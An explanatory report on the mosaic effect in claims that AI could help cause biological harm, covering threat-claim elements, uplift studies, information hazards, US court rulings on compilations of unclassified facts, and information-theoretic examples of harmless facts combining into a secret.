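# The mosaic effect in biological threat claims: when harmless details combine into a hazard

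## What is the mosaic effect, and what are the parts of a biological threat claim?

The mosaic effect occurs when separate pieces of information reveal more together than they do individually. The idea comes from intelligence work. *The ‘Mosaic’ Method and the Value of CIA Names to U.S. Adversaries* (Fredman, 2025) describes it as a principle that CIA officers learn from their first day. OMB's *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office to federal agencies, formally defines the mosaic effect as the risk that a set of data will compromise a protected interest, such as privacy or national security, once someone combines it with other available information. An agency that wants to release something sensitive must therefore first check what else is already public, "in any medium and from any source".

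The same concern applies to public statements about AI and biological weapons. Suppose a company announces that its new AI model could help bad actors cause biological harm. Nobody can test this claim, because almost any result would fit it. Now suppose the company announces instead that people with a science degree but no laboratory training are more likely to complete the planning stage of an attack if they have the model than if they have only web search. The announcement specifies an attack that uses an already known agent and causes more than 50 casualties. An evaluator could test this claim by recruiting such people, giving a random half of them the model and the rest only web search, setting everyone a harmless planning task of similar difficulty, and having experts mark the results. If the two groups did equally well, that would be evidence against the claim. Both announcements are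 invented, and neither contains anything that a person could use to hurt anyone.

Announcements like these are threat claims, public statements that some actor could cause some biological harm, here usually with help from AI. The specific version is testable largely because it gives four elements: the actor, the agent category, the stage and the scale.

### The four elements

The actor is the person or group who would do the harm. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) collected the words that twelve AI developers use for such people in their safety policies, which commit a company to extra safeguards once a model reaches some dangerous ability. Magic, writing about cyberattacks, describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million to spend on computing. Other companies write only "well-resourced" or "terrorists",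 and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no actor. Test designers need to know how much time and money the imagined actor has to decide, for example, whether the model should get five tries at a question or a hundred. Without an actor, Zhang argues, a promise of realistic testing becomes "a free-floating aspiration rather than a checkable criterion". Zhang proposes describing actors by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time.

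The agent category is the broad class of biological agent involved. In company policies, the main division is between known and novel agents, and a claim never has to name an organism. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds of three companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a lower threshold for known weapons in the hands of people with basic training, and a higher one for novel weapons. Google DeepMind has a single threshold that does not mention the distinction. The category determines whether an evaluator should look for AI that helps someone use existing knowledge, as with a known agent, or produce new knowledge, as with a novel one. A model that explains textbooks well may be no help in producing new knowledge.

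The stage is the part of the path from intention to harm where the AI is supposed to help: planning, say, or obtaining materials, production or release. Anterola and colleagues treat the path as a chain in which every link has to hold. If p₁ is the chance of getting through the first stage, p₂ the chance of getting through the next one after that success, and so on, then the chance of completing the whole attack is

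P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Suppose an attack has four stages, starting with planning, and an actor's chances of completing them are 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. These numbers are invented, and together they give the actor a one in a hundred chance of success. An AI system that made success at planning certain would raise the first number to 1 and the overall chance to two in a hundred. It would remove the planning barrier, but attacks would still be hard. If a claim about such a system doesn't name the stage, readers may wrongly conclude that AI makes attacks easy.

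The International AI Safety Report (2025), a government-backed expert review, found that general-purpose AI helps more with some stages of weapons development than others. Anterola and colleagues add that most existing tests measure the stages where the obstacle is information. Several later stages, where the obstacles are mainly physical or a matter of practical skill, have no agreed AI test. A high score on a question-and-answer test is therefore evidence about only some of these stages.

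Scale is the size of the harm. Google DeepMind writes of "severe scale", and Anthropic's upper threshold refers to damage far beyond that of COVID-19. California's AI safety law, SB 53, sets numerical thresholds of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. A claim can easily be true for fifty casualties but not for a million, so a claimant who doesn't state the scale can retreat to the smaller figure. Anterola and colleagues include scale as a separate term in their formula for expected harm, which multiplies the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success. For biology, they gave no figures for attempts or harm, and they judged the evidence too limited to support a numerical threshold.

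A claim that specifies all four elements may still be too vague. Anthropic's lower threshold describes an actor, a category and a rough scale, and is met if a model would "significantly help". According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes" this threshold. It added that the wording of its upper threshold, read literally, already fits many existing models. The problem is the word "help", which means little without a stated amount and a point of comparison.

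### Uplift and tacit knowledge

That comparison is usually called uplift, meaning the improvement in a person's performance when using an AI system, compared with a stated alternative such as web search. In OpenAI's threshold, the alternative is the tools available in 2021. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, give internet access alone as an example of a baseline. Organizations also define uplift differently, so two of them can both report it and have measured different things. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organization RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute defines it in terms of harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the difference between one version of a model and another.

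Even with a fixed definition, the result depends on whether the test measures knowledge or skill. Zhang describes a March 2026 study in which novices with several AI models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with ordinary internet search. That is a large effect on knowledge, but laboratory work also demands tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put in writing. AI systems can supply some of it. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting laboratory protocols. But a novice who gets a correct answer from a model may still be unable to do the work properly.

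Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, tried to measure that distance directly. They gave ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees, none with laboratory experience, a harmless task that took about three days. Five had the internet and an OpenAI model, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. With groups this small the difference could be luck, and experts stepped in when participants got stuck, so the pilot is more useful for designing such studies than for estimating the size of the effect. The researchers came to think that uplift is a much clearer concept once someone has described the actor, including his motives and resources. For a lone actor with poor supplies,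 the right measure might be whether he finishes at all, while for another actor it might be how much he produces.

### The dilemma

Each added detail makes a claim easier to check, but it may also help a hostile reader. He learns from the vague announcement only that AI and biology might be a dangerous combination, which he could have read anywhere. He learns from the specific one what sort of person the company worries about, with which class of agent, at which stage and at what scale. Together, these four details may suggest something that none of them suggests alone. How far harmless facts add up in this way is open to dispute, but the possibility is enough to make careful publishers hesitate.

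McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) had to balance disclosure and secrecy in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, their reporting standard for AI companies' chemical and biological tests. They ask companies to state the type of actor, the route of misuse and the AI ability of concern, and to say what finding would overturn their conclusions. They also let companies leave out sensitive details if an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, sees those details and vouches for them. Zhang points out that opacity about tests may reduce the hazard but makes it harder for outsiders to verify their quality or compare their results. Bengio and colleagues count results that developers withhold entirely among the gaps in the evidence.

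### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of his types matter for threat claims. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details, such as using fission to make a bomb, which may be all that a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that was already available but overlooked.

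The attention hazard is why "it's all public anyway", a common answer to worries about publication, is incomplete. Bostrom observes that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary faces "a vast search task" in finding the one that suits him. When defenders concentrate their public discussion on their worst vulnerabilities, they do part of the search for him. Clumsy secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

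A threat claim that names only broad categories should contain no data hazard. It might contain an idea hazard if the idea is new, and it will quite often carry some attention hazard. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recounts that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its own bioterror program. General alarm was apparently enough, so removing every detail from a claim adds less safety than it may seem to, and it prevents others from checking the claim.

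Lewis and colleagues also show why a reviewer can't judge the hazard from the information alone. The same fact can be dangerous if a rogue state has it but harmless if the person who has it is a would-be terrorist without the money, time, equipment or tacit knowledge to act on it. Easily discovered facts can instead be more dangerous in unskilled hands. A sophisticated actor probably knows them already or will soon work them out, so publication helps him little, but there may be many unskilled actors who would never have found them alone. A reviewer who asks only whether information is dangerous therefore leaves out the actor, as a vague threat claim does. The people who produce hazardous information are also often not the people who would misuse it, and their incentives differ. Funders increasingly require scientists to share their data, and universities seldom grant tenure for unpublished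 papers.

### Narrowing and enabling

The public baseline is everything relevant that a capable reader can already find openly. Lewis and colleagues reserve the high-risk label for information that gives a significant capacity for harm beyond this baseline. A compilation is an arrangement of existing pieces of information in one document or collection. The compiler may add something by selecting or ordering the pieces, judging which sources are right, or confirming information, even when the compilation looks harmless by this standard because every piece was already public. This contribution is the added value. The term goes back to the handling of government secrets, where *Classification of Compilations of Information* (Quist, 1991) treated compilations with no "substantive value added" as a separate case.

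Added details can help a hostile reader by narrowing or by enabling, and the two are often conflated in arguments about the mosaic effect. Narrowing reduces the number of scenarios that a claim could be describing, while enabling makes a harmful act easier to carry out. Suppose a security consultant warns that one of a country's 400 museums could lose a painting to thieves. If she adds that she means a small museum, in the countryside, with a recently retired guard, perhaps twelve remain, but their locks and alarms work as well as before. She has enabled a theft if the thief could beat any alarm and only needed to know where to go, but not if he can't get past the alarms. Bostrom's search task is the general form of the thief's problem of finding the right museum. For biological threats, the need for tacit knowledge is one of the barriers that can remain after the search has been narrowed.

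A threat claim is also different from a laboratory method, which is a set of instructions that can be tested by following them to see whether they give the result. A threat claim asserts that some actor could do something, and testing it takes evidence, such as a comparison between two groups of people. McCaslin and colleagues give three examples of hazardous disclosure: detailed information on acquiring weapons, detailed information on accomplishing critical parts of an attack, and little-known details about specific pathogens. A claimant can state all four elements as broad categories without disclosing any of these. The stage element is the easiest to turn into a method by adding detail. "Production" is a broad category, but a sentence about which step of production beginners usually fail at, and how the AI got them past it, is close to a method.

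## How did intelligence agencies and courts come to protect collections of harmless facts?

American courts took up the mosaic idea in the 1970s, when the government asked them to protect information that looked harmless. The rulings depended on whether someone wanted to publish the information, use it as evidence or obtain it from government files.

### From Marchetti to Sims

Victor Marchetti worked for the CIA from 1955 to 1969 and became executive assistant to its deputy director. When he joined, he promised in writing not to reveal classified information without permission. After leaving, he published a novel about a fictional intelligence agency, and in March 1972 he sent an article about his experiences as an agent to *Esquire* and six other publishers. According to the CIA's *The Marchetti Case, New Case Law*, the agency sought an injunction to stop the article. A trial judge ordered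 Marchetti to submit anything he wrote about intelligence, including fiction, thirty days before releasing it to anyone.

In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the Fourth Circuit held that the government could enforce a former CIA employee's promise of secrecy without violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech, but only for classified information that was not already public. The court used mosaic reasoning on a side issue, to explain why judges should not review the CIA's decisions to classify information. It reasoned that an item that looks trivial to an outsider "may appear of great moment" to someone with "a broad view of the scene", and that judges lack that view. The court never held that a collection of unclassified facts could become secret.

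Judge Craven agreed with the outcome but not with a flat rule against review. He would have presumed that the government was right but let a challenger try to prove that a classification was arbitrary. Later events give his view some support, because officials who did have the broad view were willing to give up about half of what they had called classified in the book Marchetti went on to write. According to *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*, an online article from Middle Tennessee State University, the government first demanded 339 deletions, then reduced the number to 168 after negotiating with Marchetti's lawyers.

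The Fourth Circuit also let Marchetti repeat whatever the government had already released, but not confirm rumors. In *Alfred A. Knopf, Inc. v. Colby* (1975), a later case about his book, the court explained that a reporter's guess is quite different from a statement by someone "in a position to know of it officially". A foreign intelligence service can rely on the insider's statement, even if it matches the reporter's word for word. The Supreme Court quoted the Fourth Circuit's explanation as recently as 2022.

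The mosaic metaphor appears in the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Halkin v. Helms* (1978). Twenty-seven people and organizations that had opposed the Vietnam War alleged that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had collected their international messages without warrants. To continue their lawsuit, they needed the NSA to say whether it had. The Secretary of Defense refused, citing the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence that would endanger national security. The plaintiffs replied that a simple yes or no would reveal nothing about the agency's methods.

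The court called this argument naive and explained what a foreign government could learn. As an invented example, suppose an embassy had communicated with three of the plaintiffs by telegram and three others by telephone. If the NSA admitted intercepting the first three plaintiffs' messages and denied intercepting the others', the embassy would have good reason to think its telegrams were unsafe and its telephone calls were safe. One answer alone would show much less. The judges upheld the privilege in full, writing that modern intelligence work is "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger business.

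Of the early opinions, this one explains most clearly how harmless answers could combine, but it is less convincing on how much was still secret. Congressional investigators had already revealed much about SHAMROCK, the program through which the NSA obtained telegrams entering and leaving the United States. The trial judge, who had heard the NSA's secret testimony, saw no danger in making the agency answer for that program. Judge Bazelon, who wanted the full court to rehear the case, objected that his colleagues had accepted the government's affidavits at face value and disregarded what was already public. In effect, he wanted them to consider how much danger the NSA's answers would add to what was already known.

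The Supreme Court's *CIA v. Sims* (1985) concerned MKULTRA, a research program on controlling human behavior that the CIA financed from 1953 to 1966. At least 80 institutions and 185 private researchers took part, many without knowing who was paying. John Sims, a lawyer, and Sidney Wolfe, a doctor, requested the names of the institutions and researchers under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records but has nine exemptions. The CIA released the grant proposals and contracts, and the names of 59 institutions that had consented. It withheld the names of the other 21 institutions and all the researchers.

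The Court ruled that the researchers were "intelligence sources", whom a 1947 statute required the Director of Central Intelligence to protect. The Director could therefore also withhold the names of their institutions, because an observer who knew about the program could often work out from a university's name who had done the research there. The ruling covered "superficially innocuous information" if it might lead someone to a source. This is narrowing, since a university's name reduces a very long list of possible researchers to a short one.

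The justices also gave an example in which the only secret is the CIA's interest in a public source. Anyone can read an obscure Eastern European technical journal, but a foreign government that learned the CIA subscribed to it might stop the agency from benefiting from the journal. Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Brennan, accepted the result but thought the majority had defined a source far too broadly. He pointed out that the majority never mentioned the separate exemption Congress had written for classified information, which came with closer review by judges.

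The D.C. Circuit quoted a sentence from a Fourth Circuit opinion about what seems trivial to the uninformed, and the Supreme Court then quoted it from the D.C. Circuit. The Fourth Circuit used the sentence in 1972 as a reason for judges not to second-guess the classification of a document. By 1985, the Supreme Court was using it to help justify withholding facts that were harmless in themselves, with great deference to the official who judged that they should be withheld. The legal scholar David Pozen later criticized such deference.

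### The compilation test

An official with a stack of unclassified documents needs a rule for deciding whether the stack is secret. Presidents supply one in executive orders on classification. President Obama (2009), in *Executive Order 13526*, allowed officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that passes two tests:

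1. The association must itself meet the standard for classification. Among other things, an official must reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage.
2. The individual items must not otherwise reveal the association.

Suppose a navy keeps two unclassified lists, one of the engineers designing its next submarine and one of staff travel. Together they show that forty of the engineers visited the same small port last spring, which suggests that the navy will base the submarine there. This link between the submarine and the port is the additional relationship. It passes the first test if an enemy could use the location to do damage, and the second because neither list reveals the link alone. If the travel list gave the submarine as the purpose of the trips, the link would fail the second test because that list alone would reveal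 it. A travel list ten times as long would fail the first test unless the extra entries revealed another damaging relationship.

President Reagan's 1982 order was looser, covering information whose disclosure officials reasonably expected to cause damage "either by itself, or in the context of other information". Quist notes that the 1978 order before it had no such phrase, and that some officials read the new words as permission to classify compilations. Quist read them more narrowly, consistent with his general view that a compilation of unclassified facts should stay unclassified if the compiler has added nothing of substance.

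The 1982 phrase did not require an official to say in which context a fact would be damaging, and almost any fact is damaging in some context. The 2009 test requires the official to find a particular relationship, and a reviewer can then check whether it is new. But the 1982 phrase also covers a single harmless fact that becomes damaging when a reader combines it with something published elsewhere. The 2009 test does not, because there is no government compilation to classify. This situation is closer to the mosaic effect as OMB defines it.

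As of mid-2024, the Department of Justice's guide to the Freedom of Information Act listed Executive Order 13526 as the order in effect and recorded that the Trump administration had retained it. The rule depends on each president's choice, because every president since Truman has issued an order, revised one or adopted a predecessor's.

### Titles, ratings and report lists

The disputes that shaped the law on compilations all predate the 2009 test, but they show the problems the test has to address. Each began with a Freedom of Information Act request for a set of items, at least some of which the government treated as unclassified.

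Morton Halperin, a former National Security Council official, had helped design the system of memoranda that presidents use to order foreign policy studies and record their decisions. He asked for the number and exact title of every such memorandum since January 20, 1969. No lists existed, so the Council's staff compiled them for him and then classified them as Secret. Some titles were classified individually, but many were not, and the government conceded that releasing a few of the unclassified titles would do no harm.

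In the D.C. District Court's *Halperin v. National Security Council* (1978), Judge Oberdorfer let the government keep both lists secret, mainly because they were in chronological order. Even with the secret titles and all the numbers blacked out, a reader could still see which subjects had reached the president and in what sequence, and so how American concerns had shifted. Halperin argued that presidents also make many decisions outside the memorandum system, so the lists would mislead foreign analysts who relied on them. The judge treated this as one expert's opinion against that of the responsible officials and deferred to the officials.

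In a footnote, he left room for a later request for the unclassified titles in "scrambled" sequence, if such a list existed. The case is a fairly clear example of added value, because the scrambled list would contain the same titles and lack only the order the compiler had supplied. Under the 2009 test, the additional relationship would be the sequence of presidential decisions, which no single title reveals.

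The records requested in *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982) had no sequence to remove. Judge Cowen, writing for the appeals court, identifies the requester as Jack Taylor, a reporter for *The Daily Oklahoman*. According to Quist, Taylor wanted the Army's ratings of its 168 major combat units in four areas of resources, 672 ratings in all. Under an Army regulation, the ratings for a single unit were unclassified. The Army said the regulation referred only to the raw data, and that it could classify the full set as a compilation in any case.

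The trial judge ordered the Army to release the ratings. He reasoned that if the ratings for one unit were unclassified, different people could each ask for a different unit's ratings until they had them all. The Army replied in an affidavit that it would have noticed such an attempt "at a very early stage" and refused the requests. In saying so, the Army partly conceded the judge's point, because if it would have refused to complete the set, not every individual rating was really available, whatever the regulation said.

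The appeals court reversed the order. *Significant New Decisions*, a note in the Justice Department newsletter FOIA Update, reports the Army's argument that the ratings "could in the aggregate provide insights into overall military capability". According to Quist, the judges also relied on affidavits from three generals that the Army had always regarded the information as classified. Soon after refusing Taylor, the Army had rewritten its regulation so that even one unit's ratings were Confidential, the lowest level of classification. People could no longer collect the set one unit at a time, which closed the gap the trial judge had found.

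It is debatable whether Taylor's ratings would pass the 2009 test. A general level of readiness is more like a total than an "association or relationship", and Quist doubts that the generals identified anything beyond what the ratings implied. The wording of the order may have mattered less than the generals' affidavits. According to the Department of Justice, the Army won the case under the 1978 order, which lacked the phrase about context.

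The Third Circuit gave the most careful analysis in *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense* (1987). The Committee, a Quaker organization, wanted the Technical Abstract Bulletins, which listed research reports written for the Defense Department and came out every two weeks. The bulletins left out Top Secret reports and any entry that was itself classified. The department argued that the lists as a whole would show the direction of American weapons research. According to Quist, another federal court had ordered the department in 1976 to release every unclassified entry in the bulletins' indexes, without ruling on whether it could classify a compilation.

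The Committee reasonably objected that a project might vanish from the bulletins either because the department had abandoned it or because it had succeeded and become Top Secret, and a reader couldn't tell which. The Third Circuit answered that a hostile government would still know that one or the other had happened, and could direct its spies to those projects. In this report's terms, the bulletins could narrow the search without enabling anyone to build a weapon.

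The judges then separated several problems that the department had treated as one, and considered what each would justify withholding. The department could delete the dates if the danger came from the sequence of reports, or delete the summaries and perhaps release the titles if it came from summaries of related reports. But the danger might also come from the number of entries released, because a viewer can guess the picture in a jigsaw puzzle before all the pieces are in place. In that case, the department should in principle release as many entries as it could without making the picture "guessable". The judges left the department to decide how many that was.

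That number is hard to choose because collecting more details can reveal more gradually. Suppose each of Taylor's 168 units was either ready or not, and half were ready. An analyst who learned the status of ten randomly chosen units could estimate the ready share only to within about 30 percentage points, using the usual 95% margin of error. With forty units, the margin would be about 14 points, and with a hundred, about 6. No single additional unit makes a harmless sample revealing, so any cutoff is partly arbitrary.

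The Third Circuit accepted that the department could classify a compilation but sent the case back because the facts were unclear. The Committee's expert looked at four of the 26 bulletins for 1983 and found that very few entries had summaries. The department's expert counted summaries in 9,083 of 12,334 entries, about 74%, but he had checked a computer file rather than the bulletins. There was also evidence that many entries appeared in a catalog available in public libraries. Judge Garth dissented, arguing that the number of summaries didn't matter once the court had accepted that titles alone could be revealing.

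Quist reports that by the time the trial court heard the case again, the department had replaced the bulletins with a version that omitted some information. The Committee took this as proof that the sensitive parts could be removed, and asked for the old bulletins with those parts taken out. The trial court refused without a written opinion, so the Third Circuit's distinctions did not change what the Committee received.

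### Publishers without a common owner

Very little of this law applies to what private organizations publish about AI and biological weapons. Under Obama's order, officials can classify information only if the US government owns or controls it, produced it, or had someone produce it. They can't classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. Halperin, Taylor and the Committee wanted documents that the government held. When they lost, the government kept the documents, but the rulings gave it no power to stop a newspaper from assembling the same picture from public sources.

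The Fourth Circuit did restrain one writer, Marchetti, but he had promised secrecy in return for access to secret information, and he could still republish what the government had released. The government went further in 1979 by trying to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it relied on a separate law about atomic secrets.

Some threat claims fall under the classification rules. If a federal agency tests an AI model, or pays a contractor to test one, it may be able to classify the results. The compilation test would then apply to a set of its unclassified reports. An AI company can bind its own employees by contract, much as the CIA bound Marchetti. Neither power extends to a rival company, a scientific journal or a researcher at a foreign university.

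Common ownership also made secrecy practical in ways private publishers can't easily copy. Because all the requests came to the Army, it could promise to notice people who asked for ratings one unit at a time. The Director of Central Intelligence could release 59 names and withhold 21 because he had the full list. Suppose instead that one AI company describes the actor its tests assumed, a journal article discusses the agent category, and another country's government publishes an estimate of scale. Nobody sees all three drafts. Whoever publishes last completes the combination, perhaps without knowing the other pieces exist, and can't withdraw those pieces.

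A private publisher can use the two questions in the compilation test, asking what new relationship its report would reveal and whether the separate pieces already reveal it. The hard part is deciding which pieces to count. Judge Oberdorfer's officials had two lists to consider, while an AI company would have to consider everything that other companies, journals and governments had published. It would also have to consider whether its report would confirm what outsiders had only guessed about a model, since the company that built and tested the model is in a position to know what it can do.

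## Can facts that are harmless one by one really add up to a hazard?

Most judges who ruled on compilations assumed that harmless facts can combine into a secret. Arvin Quist, a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear complex in Tennessee, did not. In a 1991 report that he later turned into a book chapter, he argued that a compilation should stay unclassified if every item in it is truly unclassified and the compiler has added nothing of substance. He based this partly on the reasoning that zero damage plus zero damage makes zero damage. That reasoning does not hold in general, but his main principle does not depend on it.

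### The keystone principle

When officials leave an item unclassified, they have decided that nobody needs to keep it from an adversary. The adversary can then collect all such items and arrange them himself, so classifying the government's own compilation protects nothing. Quist objected that secrecy is expensive and that officials lose credibility when they classify things they obviously can't protect. In 1956, a Defense Department committee had similarly called the department's classification of such compilations an "attempt to do the impossible".

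Quist relied on a Department of Energy rule, sometimes called the keystone principle, that nobody may divide classified information into parts that are all unclassified. He illustrated it with a secret photograph cut into puzzle pieces. At least one piece must be secret, or anyone could collect the pieces and see the picture. So if officials have correctly judged every piece to be unclassified, the picture can't be secret either. Quist concluded that when a compilation does reveal something damaging, an official has probably misjudged one of the pieces, and the remedy is to classify that piece.

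This is hard for the official, who has to assume that whoever receives an item is highly qualified in the field and knows every related unclassified fact, and then work out what that person could infer. Quist suspected that the Defense Department often resorted to classifying compilations because it marked its documents one paragraph at a time, which made connections between paragraphs easy to miss.

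Quist also uses arithmetic to argue for the same rule. Since officials may classify only what they expect to be damaging, Quist gave a Confidential item a damage of 1 on an arbitrary scale and an unclassified item a damage of 0. The total damage from any number of unclassified items is therefore 0.

Quist conceded in a footnote that this reasoning can fail if officials weigh the risks of release against the benefits, because the risks of several items may add up while their benefits overlap. Suppose ten documents each carry a risk of 1, and each would give the public the same benefit, worth 3. Each document passes when judged alone, because its benefit exceeds its risk. Released together, they carry a risk of 10 but bring a benefit of only 3. An official who kept track of earlier releases would stop after the first document, since the second would add risk and no benefit. Publishers of threat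 claims nearly always weigh risks against benefits, so this exception matters more for them than it did for Quist.

Quist's rule also doesn't cover compilations to which an expert has added something. A clerk who knows nothing about the subject can make a township map from public land records or alphabetize a list of residents. But a technical handbook requires someone who knows which figures are reliable, and a review article that points out other people's mistakes also requires expertise. He would have officials judge the expert's contribution both on its own and together with the public material around it. Many threat claims include such a contribution, because a company that reports tests of its own model has added an evaluation.

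Quist also rejected protecting a compilation that contains no expert judgment just because it took years to assemble. The argument for protecting it is that secrecy can be useful simply because it makes an adversary spend time and money, and Manhattan Project officials had used 15 person-years of work as a guideline when deciding what to declassify. Quist replied that the guideline concerned scientific work, which takes expertise to repeat, unlike these compilations. He added that most American courts don't grant copyright for labor alone, and that trade secret law gives little more support.

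That answer is reasonable for a foreign intelligence service, which has enough staff to compile the facts itself. It is much weaker for a lone actor who would give up after a month of searching, because a compilation that saves him two months could determine whether he tries at all. The comparison with copyright doesn't help much either, because copyright law determines who may profit from a compilation, and that has little to do with what a hostile reader could do with it.

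### A secret in two halves

To test the sum, let H(S) be the hazard of releasing a set of items S on top of the public baseline. H(none) is the hazard of releasing nothing, which is zero at the start. The interaction of two items, a and b, is then

I(a,b) = H(a,b) − H(a) − H(b) + H(none)

If the interaction is zero, the hazard of the pair is the sum of the two separate hazards. Quist's sum assumes zero interaction among all the items in a compilation. A positive interaction means that the pair is more hazardous than the sum of its parts, and a negative one means that the parts overlap.

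Elsewhere in the chapter, Quist allowed for overlap. He considered whether a hundred Confidential items might together deserve the next level, Secret, and noted that the items would have to be different. Disclosing a hundred access codes to the same computer would do little more damage than disclosing one. If two such codes do a damage of 1 whether one or both are disclosed, their interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. If a combined hazard can be less than the sum of its parts, there is no obvious reason why it can't be more.

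Cryptography has a clear example of individually harmless facts adding up to a hazard. Suppose a security firm has two vans, numbered 0 and 1, and one of them, van s, is carrying cash. One clerk tosses a fair coin and writes down the result, r, as 0 for heads or 1 for tails. Another clerk compares r with s and writes 0 if they match or 1 if they differ. This comparison is called "exclusive or", and its result is written s XOR r.

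| Van with the cash (s) | Coin note (r) | Comparison note (s XOR r) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A thief who finds only the coin note learns nothing about where the cash is, because the coin has nothing to do with the vans. If he finds only the comparison note and it reads 1, the second or third row of the table applies, and the cash is equally likely to be in either van. If he finds both notes, he knows which van to rob. If the hazard is 1 when he knows the van and 0 when he doesn't, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

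Information theorists use the same arrangement as their standard example of synergy, information that the whole provides but no single part does. In *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012), each input alone gives zero bits about the answer, and the two together give one bit, which is the full answer. *Bits and Pieces* (2020) explains this with two coin flips, where the two possible answers are equally likely before anyone looks at the coins and remain equally likely after someone sees one of them.

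A secret can also be split into more than two pieces. Shamir (1979) showed how to divide a secret into n pieces so that any k of them are enough to recover it, while k − 1 or fewer leave it "completely undetermined". If there are ten pieces and all ten are needed, a reviewer could study nine of them, separately and together, and find nothing wrong.

This example proves that facts that reveal nothing separately can reveal something together. It doesn't prove that this happens often, because someone has to design a secret that splits so cleanly. If the firm's coin came up heads nine times out of ten, the comparison note alone would be enough to pick the right van nine times out of ten. Ordinary facts are more like notes made with a biased coin, because each tends to reveal something on its own.

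Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues give a more natural example in *Inference and Aggregation Issues in Secure Database Management Systems*, a 1990s report for the US National Computer Security Center. Knowing that one circuit in a communications network has failed is of little use to a saboteur, but a list of every failed circuit may show him that the whole network currently depends on one remaining line. Nobody created this secret on purpose, and it lasts only until engineers repair the circuits.

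### What came out first

The two notes are a counterexample to Quist's sum but not to the keystone principle. As the principle requires, the firm has to withhold one of the notes, but it can choose which. If the coin note is already public, the comparison note is dangerous because releasing it raises the hazard from 0 to 1. If the comparison note came out first, the firm has to withhold the coin note, even though it only records a coin toss. Nobody could tell whether either note is harmless by looking at that note alone.

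Quist's demanding official can handle this as long as he reviews the notes one after the other. He approves whichever comes first, then classifies the other because he assumes its reader has seen everything already released. Adding up the notes' separate hazards gives the wrong total because both are measured against what was public before either was released. Under the keystone principle, the baseline for each note includes everything released before it.

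Quist also excluded from his rule what he called associations, where an unclassified item becomes classified because of its link to something else. The link between the coin and the van is arguably an association, and so is the "additional association or relationship" in President Obama's order on compilations. This exclusion makes Quist's rule harder to refute but also narrower. It nearly reduces to the claim that a compilation is safe unless its items are related in a revealing way.

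His remedy can fail when two people review at the same time. Suppose the firm's two clerks publish their notes on the same morning, after separate reviewers have checked each note against everything then public. The thief now has both notes, but both reviewers were right to approve, so neither made the error that Quist's theory says must have occurred. A supervisor within one agency can prevent this by having the notes reviewed one after the other, but independent publishers have no shared supervisor.

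Some computer systems decide what a person may read based on what they have already read. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) describes such a rule for analysts at financial firms, who must not use one client's secrets when advising a competitor. A new analyst may open any client's file. Once she has opened Oil Company A's file, the system blocks her from opening Oil Company B's, though she may still open a bank's. If she had opened B's file first, the system would have blocked A's instead.

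Brewer and Nash contrast this with the military approach of their day, in which permission depended on labels attached to the file and to the person. Labels don't record what someone has already read, so a manager who asks an analyst to cover for a sick colleague can't tell from the labels alone whether the analyst has already seen a competitor's file.

The Chinese Wall works because the computer records what each analyst has accessed and can block further access. A publisher has no record of what its readers have seen. The best substitute is the public baseline, the information already available to everyone. That baseline only grows, so each release may make some later release more dangerous. The burden then falls on later publishers, whose work may be more useful.

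### How many silos make a secret?

Quist took a puzzle from a 1982 article by E. Smith. If the location of one American missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified, is a list of 23 classified, or one of 498 or 499? Quist found the same difficulty in real guidance on communications security equipment, which classified any "substantially complete" inventory. He asked whether that meant 75%, 95% or 99% of the items, and doubted that any two officials would agree.

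The puzzle is hard mainly because nobody has said what the secret is. Ashby and colleagues make this point about an intelligence agency's telephone book, in which every entry is unclassified but the whole book is classified. The agency might want to hide its total size, the strength of one department or the names of a few special employees. It could release many entries and still hide its size, but it would have to withhold the entry for any employee it wanted to hide. Motro, Marks and Jajodia (1994), in *Aggregation in Relational Databases*, likewise argue that a database's owner should be able to specify which secrets need protection.

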